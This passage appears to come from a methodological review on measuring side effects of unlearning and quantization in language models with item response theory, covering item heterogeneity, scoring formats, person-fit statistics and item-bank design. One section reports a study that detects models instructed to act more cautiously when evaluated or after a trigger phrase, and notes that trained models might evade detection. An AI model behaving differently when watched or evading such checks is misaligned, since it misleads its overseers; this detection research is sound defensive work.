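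The model treats the ζ_i as random draws from a normal distribution with a mean of zero, and estimates their standard deviation, σ_ζ. If σ_ζ is zero, the treatment affects every item equally. This approach pulls the estimates for individual items towards the average, which limits false alarms when there are many items. It also lets us add a property such as topic distance to explain differences between items. We could not do this if every item had its own free parameter, because those parameters would absorb all the differences.

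The model also estimates ρ, the correlation between easiness b_i and the item-specific effect ζ_i. A positive ρ means the treatment helps more on easy items. If the treatment does harm, as unlearning does, a positive ρ means the harm is greater on hard items. In the 75 datasets, ρ ranged from almost −1 to almost 1.

The amount of variation also differed widely between interventions. A policy that promoted face masks had nearly the same effect on every COVID symptom, as we would expect if masks work by preventing infection. A vocabulary programme had very different effects on different words, perhaps because its lessons had emphasised some of them.

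### What a single average hides

If a treatment's effect varies between items, the estimated average depends on which items happen to be on the test. Gilbert and colleagues account for this with

SE² = V + σ_ζ²/I

where SE is the standard error of β, V is its squared standard error when we assume equal effects, and I is the number of items. Testing more people reduces V but not the second term. In the most extreme dataset, allowing for variation between items more than quadrupled the standard error, which is equivalent to losing fifteen-sixteenths of the participants.

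Gilbert, Hieronymus and colleagues (2024) checked this in *Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression*, using simulated trials of 300 to 1,000 patients and questionnaires of 8 to 20 items. When they ignored variation between items, the estimated average effect was still about right, but its standard error was up to 50 percent too small. Researchers measuring side effects would make the same mistake if they tested many models on the same 20 allergy questions and drew a conclusion about allergies in general.

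Ignoring the variation can also lead researchers to attribute an effect to the wrong cause. *Disentangling Person-Dependent and Item-Dependent Causal Effects* (Gilbert, Miratrix and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three items of easiness −1, 0 and 1. In one version, the treatment helps weak students and harms strong ones, changing the log-odds by −0.28 times the student's initial ability. In the other, it affects all students alike but changes the log-odds on each item by that item's easiness, so it helps students on the easy item and harms them on the hard one.

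In both versions, the expected score out of 3 rises from 0.89 to 1.05 for a student of ability −1 and falls from 2.11 to 1.95 for a student of ability 1. We can therefore distinguish the two treatments from the answers to individual items, but not from the total scores. The weaker student's chance of answering the easy item correctly rises from 50 to 57 percent in the first version and to 73 percent in the second. For the hard item, the chance starts at 12 percent, then rises to 15 percent in the first version and falls to 5 percent in the second.

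In the antidepressant study's simulations, when ρ was far from zero, a model that assumed equal effects on all items falsely showed the treatment working differently for patients with different starting values. Allowing the effects to vary and to correlate with item location removed this false interaction. Similarly, an intervention that reduces performance only on hard questions could appear to harm strong language models more than weak ones, because the weak models were already failing those questions.

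In practice the correction can be small. In a trial with 2,174 pupils, a reading programme seemed to help those with higher initial scores more (interaction 0.08, standard error 0.04). Its effects were largest on the hardest items (ρ = −0.74), and Gilbert and colleagues conclude that this correlation produced the apparent advantage for stronger pupils. But allowing for the correlation lowered the interaction only to 0.06, though it was no longer statistically significant.

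### Which symptoms antidepressants relieve

The antidepressant study pooled 24 trials that compared selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), a common class of antidepressant, with a placebo. It used only the 5,313 of the 8,262 participants who still had ratings after six weeks, so the results describe people who stayed in treatment. Clinicians rated each patient on the 17 items of the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale. A negative effect means milder symptoms.

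| Assumption about the effect | Estimated effect (standard error), in logits | σ_ζ |
|---|---|---|
| The same on all 17 symptoms | −0.224 (0.027) | 0 |
| Varies between symptoms | −0.204 (0.052) | 0.18 |
| Varies, with a separate average for six core symptoms | −0.111 (0.050) on the other eleven, −0.376 on the six | 0.13 |

Allowing the effect to vary hardly changed the average but nearly doubled its standard error. The formula gives the same standard error, since 0.027² + 0.18²/17 is about 0.052². For a new symptom of a similar kind, the 95 percent prediction interval ran from −0.58 to 0.17, so the drugs could make some symptoms worse. This is plausible because SSRIs can cause insomnia and loss of appetite, and the scale has items on sleep and weight.

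The correlation ρ was about −0.5, so the drugs seemed to help most with the most common symptoms. But several of those symptoms were among six, including low mood and guilt, that earlier researchers had identified as the core of depression. Adding a term for that group to the model brought ρ close to zero and halved the variance of the item effects. The apparent effect of how common a symptom was seems to have come mostly from what kind of symptom it was. In a ripple curve, the apparent effect of distance could likewise come from difficulty, or the reverse.

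### Adding topic distance

For a study of side effects, we can write the log-odds of a correct answer as

logit P = θ + b_i + T(β + γd_i + ζ_i)

where T is 0 for the original model and 1 for the changed one, and d_i is the topic distance of item i. The ability θ belongs to the original model. The change in log-odds is β on an average item at distance zero, and it differs by γ for each further unit of distance. Damage makes β negative, and a positive γ means that the damage fades with distance. The last term, ζ_i, covers whatever distance does not explain, such as an allergy question that suffered more than others equally far from virology. The choice of zero point can move part of β into general ability, but it leaves γ unchanged.

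Each item needs a single distance, so we would use its smallest distance from any seed topic. If we measured distance in raw ranks, we would be assuming that damage changes as much between ranks 1 and 51 as between ranks 501 and 551, which seems unlikely. The logarithm of the rank or a few broad bands would probably work better. Estimating a separate change for each band first would show whether a straight line is reasonable.

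In the following constructed example, two tests have the same ripple curve but different values of γ. Questions within a band are equally hard, discrimination is 1, and there is no guessing.

| Distance | Loss in points, both tests | Accuracy, test A | Loss in logits, test A | Accuracy, test B | Loss in logits, test B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.7 | 62.2 → 42.6 | 0.80 | 81.8 → 62.1 | 1.01 |
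| 1 | 14.9 | 81.8 → 66.8 | 0.80 | 81.8 → 66.8 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 5.2 | 95.3 → 90.0 | 0.80 | 81.8 → 76.5 | 0.32 |

On test A, the model lost 0.8 logits at every distance, so β = −0.8 and γ = 0. The curve slopes only because the distant questions are easier. On test B, the questions are equally hard at every distance, but the curve still slopes. A straight line through the three losses gives β = −1.05 and γ = 0.34.

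RippleBench's flat baseline largely rules out this cause. But the spread of difficulty within each band could still produce a slope, so we need to know how difficult each question is.

For questions with four answer options, the formula also needs a guessing floor, P = 0.25 + 0.75σ(θ + b_i + …). If test A had four options and we left out the floor, a loss of 0.8 logits at both distances would look like 0.65 at distance 0 and 0.79 at distance 2, so damage would appear to grow with distance.

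A different error arises if the intervention really lowers performance by more logits on hard questions. Suppose the loss shrinks by 0.2 logits for each logit of easiness, and questions become one logit easier with each band of distance. A model without a term for this would give γ = 0.2, although distance makes no difference among equally hard questions. Including the correlation ρ does not solve the problem, because the model assumes that b_i and ζ_i are unrelated to distance. We have to add easiness inside the bracket, as a term κb_i, and let the average easiness depend on distance. If nearly all the distant questions are easy and nearly all the close ones are hard, even this model can't separate the two influences, and the standard error of γ will be large.

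### Fitting the model to one pair

Researchers who have only an original model and one changed version can still estimate γ. Among the answers that changed, the log-odds that the change was from right to wrong are

−(β + γd_i + ζ_i)

because ability and easiness cancel, as they did in the ratio of losses to gains. An ordinary logistic regression of "loss or gain" on distance, using only the changed answers, therefore estimates β and γ without any difficulty estimates. Suppose 300 answers at distance 0 changed from right to wrong and 100 from wrong to right, and that the counts at distance 2 were 150 and 100. The estimated losses are ln 3 = 1.10 and ln 1.5 = 0.41 logits. This gives γ = 0.35, with a standard error of 0.09 if the items are independent.

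The earlier cautions about guessing and independence apply here too. The regression also discards all the unchanged answers, and we can't use it to find out whether the damage was greater on hard questions, because that requires b_i.

### Terms for the question writer and the topic

If both people and a language model wrote questions, we can add a variable w_i that is 1 for machine-written questions and 0 for the others:

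logit P = θ + b_i + T(β + γd_i + φw_i + ψw_i d_i + u_t + ζ_i).

The coefficient φ is the difference in damage between machine-written and human-written questions at distance zero, and ψ is the difference in slope. Machine-written questions may also be easier to begin with, but b_i already covers that. A positive φ would mean that the changed model kept more of its ability on machine-written questions, even after adjusting for how easy they are. This would be evidence that difficulty doesn't fully explain the gap between WMDP and its neighbours. At present φ and γ are hard to separate, because the human-written questions all concern the target itself. Estimating ψ requires human-written questions at several distances.

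The term u_t is an effect shared by all questions on topic t. In an earlier reading study that Gilbert and colleagues cite, letting the treatment effect vary by passage explained about 90 percent of the variation between items. Questions about the same Wikipedia article could easily share an effect in the same way.

Leaving out u_t would make the results look too precise. Suppose that the topic effects have a standard deviation of 0.4 logits and the remaining item effects one of 0.3, and that 2,700 questions at one distance come from 540 articles. The contribution of this variation to the standard error of the average loss is

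√(0.4²/540 + 0.3²/2,700) ≈ 0.018

compared with 0.010 if we treated all the questions as unrelated. If the shared effects belonged to 30 broad fields instead of 540 articles, it would be 0.073. More questions on the same fields would hardly reduce that figure. Sampling a few questions from many fields would also make the model easier to fit, which matters because the computation can become prohibitive when there are many items and many test-takers.

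### Difficulty from models outside the comparison

Including the changed models when estimating b_i contaminates the difficulty estimates with the damage we want to measure. Suppose half the calibration models have unlearned virology and lost one logit on a question about allergies. The question's estimated easiness will be about half a logit too low, so it will look harder than it was, and adjusting for difficulty can remove part of the damage.

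Using only the original models to estimate difficulty avoids this problem but brings back regression to the mean, because lucky answers make a question look easier and make the later loss look larger. Suppose the intervention had no effect, and 50 original and 50 changed models answer each question, with about half of each group correct. If true easiness has a standard deviation of 1, estimated easiness and estimated change will have a correlation of about −0.2, so performance would seem to fall more on easy questions. Estimating everything in one step largely avoids this error, but it requires many original models.

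Difficulties estimated from other, unmodified models do not share these errors, but they may be wrong for the model under study, for example if it is unusually good at virology. To check, we can compare the model's predicted and actual accuracy at each distance before the intervention. If they differ, adding a distance term outside the bracket, where it also applies to the original model, would correct the average error.

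### Several abilities, uneven effects and the choice of scale

The statistical model gives each language model a single ability, θ, but unlearning may lower ability in biology without affecting arithmetic. In that case, γ would partly measure how much biology the questions at each distance contain. We could check for this by giving every topic its own effect and testing whether a straight line in distance fits much worse.

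*Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes* (Fu and Green, 2025) makes a similar comparison for an experiment in which canvassers talked to voters about immigration. The experiment measured outcomes on two scales, one for attitudes to immigrants and one for views on policy. A model with a single underlying attitude fitted about as well as one with separate effects on each scale (p = 0.98). Hundreds of topics would be a much harder test of a single line than these two scales.

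Fu and Green also criticise a hierarchical IRT model that Stoetzer, Zhou and Steenbergen proposed for experiments. The model assumes that a treatment changes everyone's ability by the same amount. In a simulation where the treatment raised every person's ability by 2, the model recovered the effect. When the effects still averaged 2 but varied between people with a standard deviation of 1, its estimate was substantially biased.

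The unit of measurement may be part of the reason. The hierarchical model uses the spread of ability within the groups as its unit, and uneven effects widen that spread among treated people. In the simulation, the variance would be 1 in the control group and 2 in the treated group. If the unit became the pooled standard deviation, √1.5, an effect of 2 would appear as about 1.6. The model that Gilbert and colleagues use sets its unit by fixing every item's discrimination at 1, so its bias may differ. But it also assumes an equal spread of ability in both groups.

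Side-effect studies have an advantage over drug trials because we can test a language model both before and after an intervention, whereas a patient receives either the drug or the placebo. With several base models, we can therefore add a term inside the bracket for how much each model's loss differs from the average.

The result also depends on the logit scale. On test A, the losses were exactly equal in logits. With the normal curve instead of the logistic, a common alternative of nearly the same shape, they would be 0.50, 0.47 and 0.39 units, and a gentle slope would return. A small γ could therefore come from the choice of curve. Unequal discriminations can also create a false slope, so we would have to multiply the effects of the intervention by a_i.

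Logits are also hard to interpret for anyone who only wants to know how often the changed model will be wrong. It would be clearer to report γ in logits together with the fall in accuracy that the fitted model predicts at each distance for a fixed, published set of questions. The antidepressant study suggests dividing the estimates by the standard deviation of ability, but Fu and Green object that such units depend on the sample. For language models, the rescaled estimates would change with every new set of models.

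## Lost knowledge or a changed way of answering

The regression treats every wrong answer as evidence of lower ability. But a changed model may be marked wrong because it refuses to answer, writes its answer in a form the scorer does not recognise, or no longer writes coherent text. No estimate of difficulty or topic distance can correct for this, because the error is already in the table of right and wrong answers.

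### Failing a question without losing the fact

*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) describes a model that learned one task and then trained on another. Within 150 training steps, its accuracy on the old task fell from nearly 100 percent to about 10 percent. Brief retraining on half of the old questions largely restored its accuracy on the other half, so the model must still have had most of the knowledge. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) concludes that accuracy at a single point in training can't show whether knowledge was erased or only hidden.

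Unlearning can hide knowledge in a similar way. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that unlearning suppressed the usual phrasing of answers about authors much more than the facts in them. A model may also be able to infer a deleted fact from others it still knows. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, give the example of a model that no longer says Mount Fuji is a volcano, but still knows that the mountain has a crater and that volcanic activity forms craters. They found that tests which ask only for the deleted fact tend to overestimate how much a model has unlearned.

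At the other extreme, the model may hardly be answering. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) reports attempts to remove an impolite manner from Llama-3.1-8B. For one result, only 19 of the 250 responses were fit to judge, and for another, only 3 were. The impoliteness seemed to have gone, but mostly because the model's output had collapsed.

### Scoring by letter or by text

Even on a multiple-choice question, there are several ways to decide which answer a model gave. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, compare two common ones. Letter scoring shows the model the question with its four options and picks the most probable letter:

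argmax over ℓ in {A, B, C, D} of Pr(ℓ | question and options).

Text scoring shows the question alone and picks the option whose wording is the most probable continuation:

argmax over the four options a of (1/|a|) log Pr(a | question)

where |a| is the length of the option in tokens. Dividing by the length stops short options from winning automatically, but an option made of common words still has an advantage.

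Letter scoring can hide a refusal completely. Suppose the correct answer is B, and the original model gives B a probability of 0.70, the other three letters 0.28 together, and everything else 0.02. After unlearning, the model usually starts an apology instead, so these probabilities become 0.10, 0.04 and 0.86. B still has 71 percent of the probability assigned to the four letters, so the letter score does not change, even though the model will usually refuse when it writes its own answer.

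Feng and colleagues found such disagreements in Zephyr-7B. They compared the original model with two unlearned versions on 100 questions from each of WMDP's three subjects, and measured how easily a short added string could get each model to answer correctly.

| What counted as correct | Representation misdirection | Negative preference optimization |
|---|---|---|
| Right letter beats the other three | Slightly lower success than the original | Slightly lower |
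| Right letter is the most probable of all possible outputs | Much lower | Much lower |
| Model writes out the correct answer | Lower on biology and cybersecurity | Tends to be higher |

The difference between the first two rows suggests that the unlearned models had partly stopped replying with letters, although they could still tell the options apart. The last row leads to the opposite conclusion about negative preference optimization. A study that used only one of these rules could find the same model slightly changed, thoroughly unlearned, or worse than before, depending on the rule.

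Attempts to recover the knowledge give equally mixed results. Some seem highly successful under letter scoring but much less so when the model has to produce the text. Feng and colleagues also warn that these attempts can teach a model something new. They trained Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on some multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy then rose on questions about other invented authors, whom it could not have read about. A recovered score therefore does not prove that the model had retained the knowledge.

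They recommend reporting results for every format side by side. When measuring side effects, researchers also need these scores for the original model, because it too may do better in one format than in another.

### The same claims in four formats

If a model has lost a fact, it should do no better than guess on any question about that fact, whatever the format. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, provide data that come close to testing this. They extracted claims from scientific papers and wrote up to eight questions on each, two in each of four formats. They divided the questions into two forget sets that covered the same claims in different words, and unlearned one set at a time.

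The following error rates are for the model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct after it unlearned the first set of computer science questions by gradient difference.

| Format | Errors on the unlearned set | Errors on the other set |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 15.2% | 6.5% |
| Fill in the blank | 38.6% | 17.3% |
| Assertion and reason | 50.6% | 17.6% |
| True or false | 67.3% | 0.0% |

The unlearned model got 15 percent of the multiple-choice questions wrong, while a model that had lost the claims and was guessing would get about 75 percent wrong. On the other set, its overall accuracy fell from 89.2 percent before unlearning to 88.2 percent after. Paul and colleagues conclude that current methods suppress particular wordings and leave most of the underlying claims in place. Their results do not include the original model's errors in each format, so we can't tell exactly how much unlearning damaged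 performance in each.

Guessing on true-or-false questions would produce about 50 percent errors, so lost knowledge alone does not explain why a model gets 67 percent wrong. The model may have learned to answer "False". In the sample claims that Paul and colleagues print, the first true-or-false statement is true and the second is false. If they put the first statements in one forget set and the second in the other, a new preference for "False" would cause many errors on the first set and none on the second. Unlearning the second set produced the reverse pattern, with 49.5 percent errors on that set and 1.0 percent on the first. Reporting accuracy separately for true and false statements would show whether the model had come to prefer one answer.

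Assertion-and-reason questions ask whether an assertion and a reason are each true and whether the reason explains the assertion. The model often classified both statements correctly but answered that the reason did not explain the assertion. Paul and colleagues take this to mean that the model kept the facts but lost the relation between them. But for some of the forget questions, the correct answer is that the reason explains the assertion, so unlearning may instead have trained the model to avoid that answer.

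They checked for a preference for particular positions by asking ten multiple-choice questions with the options in all 24 possible orders. Correct answers fell from 227 of 240 to 114, in a pattern that a preference for one letter would not easily explain. But there were only ten questions, and the total doesn't show whether the model lost five of them completely or became unsure of all ten. In another test, with 50 open-ended questions, the average negative log-likelihood of the expected answer rose from 1.39 to 2.59. The model had become less likely to write that answer, but it may have lost the fact or may now phrase it differently.

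### Answer patterns that do not fit the ability

Asking every question in several formats takes a lot of work, whereas person-fit statistics use the answers a researcher already has. They measure how well one test-taker's pattern of right and wrong answers fits that test-taker's estimated ability. A typical sign of misfit is a Guttman error, in which someone misses an easy question but gets a harder one right.

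One of the most popular person-fit statistics is l_z. Sinharay (2026), in *Simplicity Above Elegance*, gives it in the form

l_z = Σ(X_i − P_i)w_i / √(Σw_i² P_i(1 − P_i)), where w_i = ln(P_i/(1 − P_i)).

X_i is 1 if the answer to item i is correct and 0 if not, and P_i is the probability of a correct answer at the test-taker's ability. The weight w_i is the logit of P_i, so it is positive for easy items and negative for hard ones. Either missing an easy item or passing a hard one lowers l_z. The denominator standardizes the result, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 when the response model is correct.

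Suppose a Rasch test has 20 easy items with b = −2 and 20 hard items with b = 2. One model gets 18 easy and 2 hard items right, and another gets 15 easy and 5 hard items right. Both score 20, so both have an estimated ability of 0. The first model has an l_z of 0.4, and the second has an l_z of −2.6. The usual rule, given in *A Two-Step Method Based on lz∗ for Identifying Effortful Respondents* (Chen, Liu and Liu, 2026), counts values below −1.645 as misfit, so it flags only the second model.

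This rule flags too few cases when we have to estimate ability from the same answers, because the estimate adapts to them and makes the pattern look more normal. For the Rasch model, the corrected variance under the square root is

Σw_i²v_i − (Σw_i v_i)²/Σv_i, where v_i = P_i(1 − P_i).

The correction is zero in the example because the easy and hard items balance. On a test with 30 items that are two logits below the model's ability and 10 that are one logit above it, the correction removes a quarter of the variance. Without the correction, the rule would flag about 3 percent of normal patterns instead of 5 percent.

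Poor item estimates also weaken the test. Chen, Liu and Liu cite a simulation in which the chance of detecting careless test-takers with the corrected statistic fell from 0.96 to 0.76 as their share of the calibration data rose from 10 to 30 percent. Changed models could distort the item estimates in the same way, which is another reason to calibrate on unmodified models.

According to *Reducing Calibration Bias for Person Fit Assessment by Mixture Model Expansion*, l_z detects random answers best and is less sensitive to someone who always picks the same option. Counting how often a model chooses each letter, which is already advisable when the answer key is uneven, would help to catch a model that does this.

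*Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025) applied a person-fit statistic to language models on medical topics and found unusual patterns at every level of accuracy, but especially where ability was low. Some weak models correctly answered hard questions that they were expected to miss, perhaps by guessing. An intervention could therefore worsen the fit simply by lowering ability. It would be fairer to compare the changed model with unmodified models of equally low ability.

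### Detecting models that were told to behave differently

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested person-fit on models whose behaviour they had deliberately changed. Their calibrated items were 196 harmful requests from HarmBench. They told each model that it was being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. This instruction applied to every request, only to the category of harm on which the model was weakest, or only when a trigger phrase appeared. They used three wordings of it, which they called plain, persona and incentive.

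They flagged any run with an l_z of −0.87 or less, a cutoff that also flags 10 percent of ordinary models.

| Where the instruction applied | Plain | Persona | Incentive | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One category of harm | 10 of 11 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 90% |
| After a trigger phrase | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 97% |
| Every request | 2 of 11 | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 35% |

Person-fit flagged 80 to 100 percent of the selective runs in each group but only about a third of the uniform ones. A model that is more cautious about everything looks much like an ordinary model with a higher "ability", which on this test means a stronger tendency to refuse.

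To detect the uniform runs, the researchers re-estimated each model's ability from 40 items and compared it with its earlier ability. Uniform instructions had raised ability by a median of 1.69 logits, and selective ones by only 0.24 to 0.35. The comparison detected 84 percent of the uniform runs, and the two tests together detected 94 to 97 percent of the runs of each type. The individual rates are rough because each cell had 10 or 11 runs. The researchers note that a model trained to evade detection might be harder to detect than one following an instruction.

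Comparing answers one by one is more sensitive than either test. Among unmodified models, 41 pairs were too similar in ability for a 40-item test to separate, yet the two models in a pair disagreed on a median of 1,052 items. Some of this disagreement is noise, and the amount depends on how the answers are scored. When the researchers asked the same model service the same questions again, the scores typically changed on 2.8 percent of items with one automatic judge and on 25 percent with another.

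### The same tests after unlearning or quantization

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues suggest using short tests to detect changes caused by quantization, but did not try this. Forty items may be too few to detect them. If a model has an even chance on every item and all discriminations are 1, its estimated ability has a standard error of 1/√(40 × 0.25) = 0.32 logits. Even if we knew the model's ability before quantization exactly, a drop would have to exceed about 0.6 logits to be significant. The drops estimated earlier for 4-bit quantization were all smaller than that. Items with a discrimination of 2 would halve the threshold.

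With enough items, each combination of results narrows down what the intervention did, but none rules out the possibility that the model has kept its knowledge.

| Result after the change | If the model lost knowledge | If it kept its knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Lower ability, normal fit | Quantization weakened every skill by a similar amount | The model now declines questions it is unsure about |
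| Similar ability, worse fit | Unlearning removed a few easy facts from a broad test | Certain words in a question now trigger a refusal |
| Lower ability, worse fit | Unlearning removed many easy facts on one topic | The scorer can't read some of the answers, easy ones included |
| No clear change | The model lost facts it rarely got right before | Only its style changed |

The model in the earlier example got 18 easy and 2 hard items right. If formatting errors spoiled six of its easy answers, its estimated ability would fall from 0 to −1.3 and its l_z from 0.4 to −1.7, just past the usual cutoff. Both numbers would be the same if it had forgotten six easy facts instead, because the formula uses only whether each answer is right or wrong.

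The HarmBench experiment shows the same thing with real models. The researchers changed only the instructions, so every model they flagged still had all its knowledge. A poor fit or a lower estimated ability therefore doesn't prove that knowledge is gone. A normal result doesn't prove that knowledge is intact either, because the fit improves when a model loses a fact it was expected not to know.

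*Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that quantizing an unlearned model can bring back information that seemed forgotten. A score could therefore rise after quantization, even though quantization usually lowers scores.

### Looking for side effects in free text

All these tests need questions with a right answer, so they can find damage only on topics someone thought to ask about. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) instead compare the responses of the original and changed models to the same prompts, sorted into groups of related ones. Another language model reads about 20 pairs of responses from a group and proposes a difference between the two models. Without being told which model wrote each response, a judge model then scores how well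 new responses from the same group match the description of the original or the changed model.

The researchers count the difference as validated if the judge can separate the two models better than chance after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. They measure its strength by the AUC, the probability that the judge's scores put a random pair of responses, one from each model, in the right order. The AUC ranges from 0.5 for chance to 1 for perfect separation. As a check, they told a model to adopt each of 36 personas, and the method identified the persona in every run.

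They then applied it to three real interventions, using prompts about personality and values (Persona), prompts to complete descriptions of people and other subjects (BOLD), and questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA).

| Intervention | Persona, of 135 | BOLD, of 50 | TruthfulQA, of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Ten factual edits with ROME | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
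| Unlearning Harry Potter | 0 | 10.0 | 0.7 |

The numbers are validated differences, averaged over three runs. The editing result is the best evidence that fixed-choice tests can miss a side effect. The edited model had hardly changed when the researchers compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" on the Persona questions. But in free text, it often drifted to the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, and described entertainers as political figures. One of the edits was about Tirana, Albania's capital.

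The unlearned model, a version of Llama2-7B, more often left blanks, gave vague descriptions or got people's roles wrong when it completed BOLD prompts. These effects were modest, with a highest AUC of 0.644. That is a gap of about half a standard deviation between the two models' scores if both are normally distributed with equal spread. Pope and colleagues did not give this model a matching multiple-choice test, so we don't know whether one would have missed the change. *Between Suppression and Collapse* (2026) offers some support for that possibility, because other unlearned models' scores on small multiple-choice samples barely changed, although the paper warns against treating the unlearning as uniformly clean.

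A validated difference is a description that helps tell two models apart, not a measurement of lost ability. The unlearned model's blanks could mean that it has lost the information about who someone is, or that it retains the information but has become less likely to give names. The method can also miss rare failures and anything the prompts do not bring out, as the contrast between Persona and BOLD shows. It is most useful for deciding what to test. After seeing the blanks, a researcher could ask the same model about the same people in several formats and check whether it still recognises a name that it no longer writes.

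## What a calibrated item bank would require

Comparing free-text responses can suggest where to look for damage, but measuring it requires questions of known difficulty. An item bank is a collection of such questions that researchers can use to build comparable tests. RippleBench could supply many of the questions, but it could not supply their difficulty levels.

A bank for side-effect studies needs questions at every combination of topic distance, difficulty and author. Five bands of distance, three levels of difficulty and two kinds of author (people and a language model) make 30 combinations. Missing combinations would make it harder to separate the effects of distance, difficulty and author. In each combination, A, B, C and D should be the correct answer equally often. Researchers should specify the anchor items before they test the changed model, and calibrate every item on models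 that have not undergone the intervention.

### Item information and test length

Item information measures how precisely the answer to an item locates a model's ability. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, give the general formula

I(θ) = (dP/dθ)² / (P(1 − P))

where P is the chance of a correct answer and dP/dθ is how steeply it rises with ability. Under the two-parameter model this equals a²P(1 − P). As Hofmann and colleagues note, it reaches its maximum of a²/4 when the item's difficulty equals the model's ability. The information from separate items adds up, and the standard error of the estimated ability is 1 divided by the square root of the total.

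A loss is the difference between two estimated abilities, so the errors of both count. Suppose there is no guessing, a = 1, the model has an even chance on every item, and its answers before and after the intervention are independent. Each item then provides 0.25 units of information on each occasion, and with n items

SE² = 1/(0.25n) + 1/(0.25n) = 8/n.

We need 800 items to estimate a capability loss with a standard error of 0.1 logits. A loss of 0.3 logits would then be three standard errors, and a test at the 5 percent level would detect it about 85 percent of the time. To measure the loss this precisely in each band of distance, we need 800 items per band.

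The number of items needed rises quickly when they are too easy or too hard for the model. The table gives the number needed for the same precision, assuming that the items provide equal information before and after the change, which is close enough when the loss is small.

| Share the model answers correctly | Items needed, no guessing | Items needed, four options |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 950 | 19,300 |
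| 50% | 800 | 1,800 |
| 80% | 1,250 | 1,500 |
| 95% | 4,200 | 4,400 |

The best four-option items are those the model answers correctly about 68 percent of the time. Items it answers correctly at a rate close to chance are far worse than items it almost always answers correctly.

Items with a discrimination of 2 would cut these numbers to a quarter, but relying on that is risky. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that problems with estimated item properties are more likely when there are few test-takers. Information depends on the square of discrimination, so if the true discrimination were 1.4 instead of 2, the items would provide only about half the information we expected.

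Several questions on the same topic also provide less information than the same number on different topics. If r is the correlation between the changes on two questions from one topic, using five questions per topic multiplies the number needed by 1 + 4r. With r = 0.2, the 800 items become 1,440, on 288 topics. The correlation may be much lower, since topic effects with a standard deviation of 0.4 logits, as in the earlier regression example, imply an r of only about 0.02. This is because the noise in single answers is much larger than the topic effects. But r would be higher if one question gave away the answer to another. Li and colleagues looked for pairs of items whose answers remained correlated after allowing for ability. On two benchmarks, about 1 percent of pairs exceeded their threshold of 0.2, which they attribute to shared templates or overlapping topics. RippleBench may have more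 such pairs because it draws five questions from one list of facts.

### When the two sets of answers are not independent

A model often gives the same answer before and after a small change, which makes a fall in accuracy easier to detect. Kübler and colleagues calculate that when accuracy is about 50 percent and 10 percent of answers switch between right and wrong, treating the two scores as independent overstates the uncertainty in their difference by a factor of 2.2. Comparing the answers question by question gives the same precision with a fifth as many questions, or 160 instead of 800.

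Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, provide a formula for planning such a test. With m questions and a share ρ of flips, a test has at least an 80 percent chance of detecting any fall in accuracy larger than

2.8√(ρ/m).

For 500 questions, if 10 percent of answers flip, the limit is 4.0 points. A comparison of four models with their 4-bit versions on four benchmarks found 16 differences, all smaller than that. The largest, 3.2 points, would exceed the limit if only 5 percent of answers had flipped. The individual answers were not kept, so the flip rate could not be checked.

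A method can detect a loss and still misstate its size in logits. In the example with 160 questions, a drop of 0.3 logits lowers accuracy from 50 to 42.5 percent. If 10 percent of answers flip, about 14 go from right to wrong and 2 from wrong to right. The ratio of losses to gains then gives a drop of ln 7, or about 1.9 logits, more than six times the true value. Comparing two ability estimates based on calibrated difficulties would still give 0.3. This is one of the best reasons to build a bank, because the ratio works only when the answers are independent.

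### Questions that suit the model before and after

Weiss (2011) explains in *Better Data From Better Measurements Using Computerized Adaptive Testing* that a "peaked" test, whose items all have about the same difficulty, measures test-takers less precisely the further their ability is from that difficulty. Suppose 800 items match the original model's ability and unlearning lowers it by 3 logits. Assuming no guessing, the standard error of the estimated loss is 0.18. If half of the items were 3 logits easier, it would be 0.13. Bands close to the target therefore need many questions that are easy for the original model, even though those questions add little precision when the loss is small.

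This spread increases the number of items needed. Suppose a third of the items in a band match the model's ability, a third are 1.5 logits easier and a third 1.5 logits harder, all with four options. A standard error of 0.1 logits then requires about 1,900 items per band, or nearly 10,000 for five bands. If people wrote half the items in each band, the difference in loss between human-written and machine-written items would have a standard error of about 0.2 logits within each band.

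### How many models to calibrate on

*Model or Scaffold?* (2026), which applies IRT to coding agents, cites a warning that 30 test-takers are too few to recover item properties well. The paper also follows the same source's advice to simulate answers from the fitted model and check whether the analysis recovers the values used to generate them.

Leave-one-out checks can make much smaller panels look adequate. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) estimated difficulties from 12 models, then re-estimated them leaving out one model at a time. The new estimates had an average correlation of at least 0.97 with the original ones on every benchmark. But each pair of estimates shared 11 models, so this does not show that 12 different models would give similar estimates.

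Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, used only nine models but collected 40 answers per item from each. Leaving out one model typically moved an item's estimated difficulty by about 0.1 logits, but the largest 5 percent of shifts exceeded 0.34 to 0.52 logits, depending on the category. Typical shifts were 2.5 to 3.6 times as large as sampling error alone would produce. Collecting more answers from each model reduces sampling error, but it doesn't make nine models representative of other models.

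These errors in item difficulty matter less when the original and changed models answer the same items than when they answer different ones, because an error in a shared item affects both ability estimates and mostly cancels out of the difference between them.

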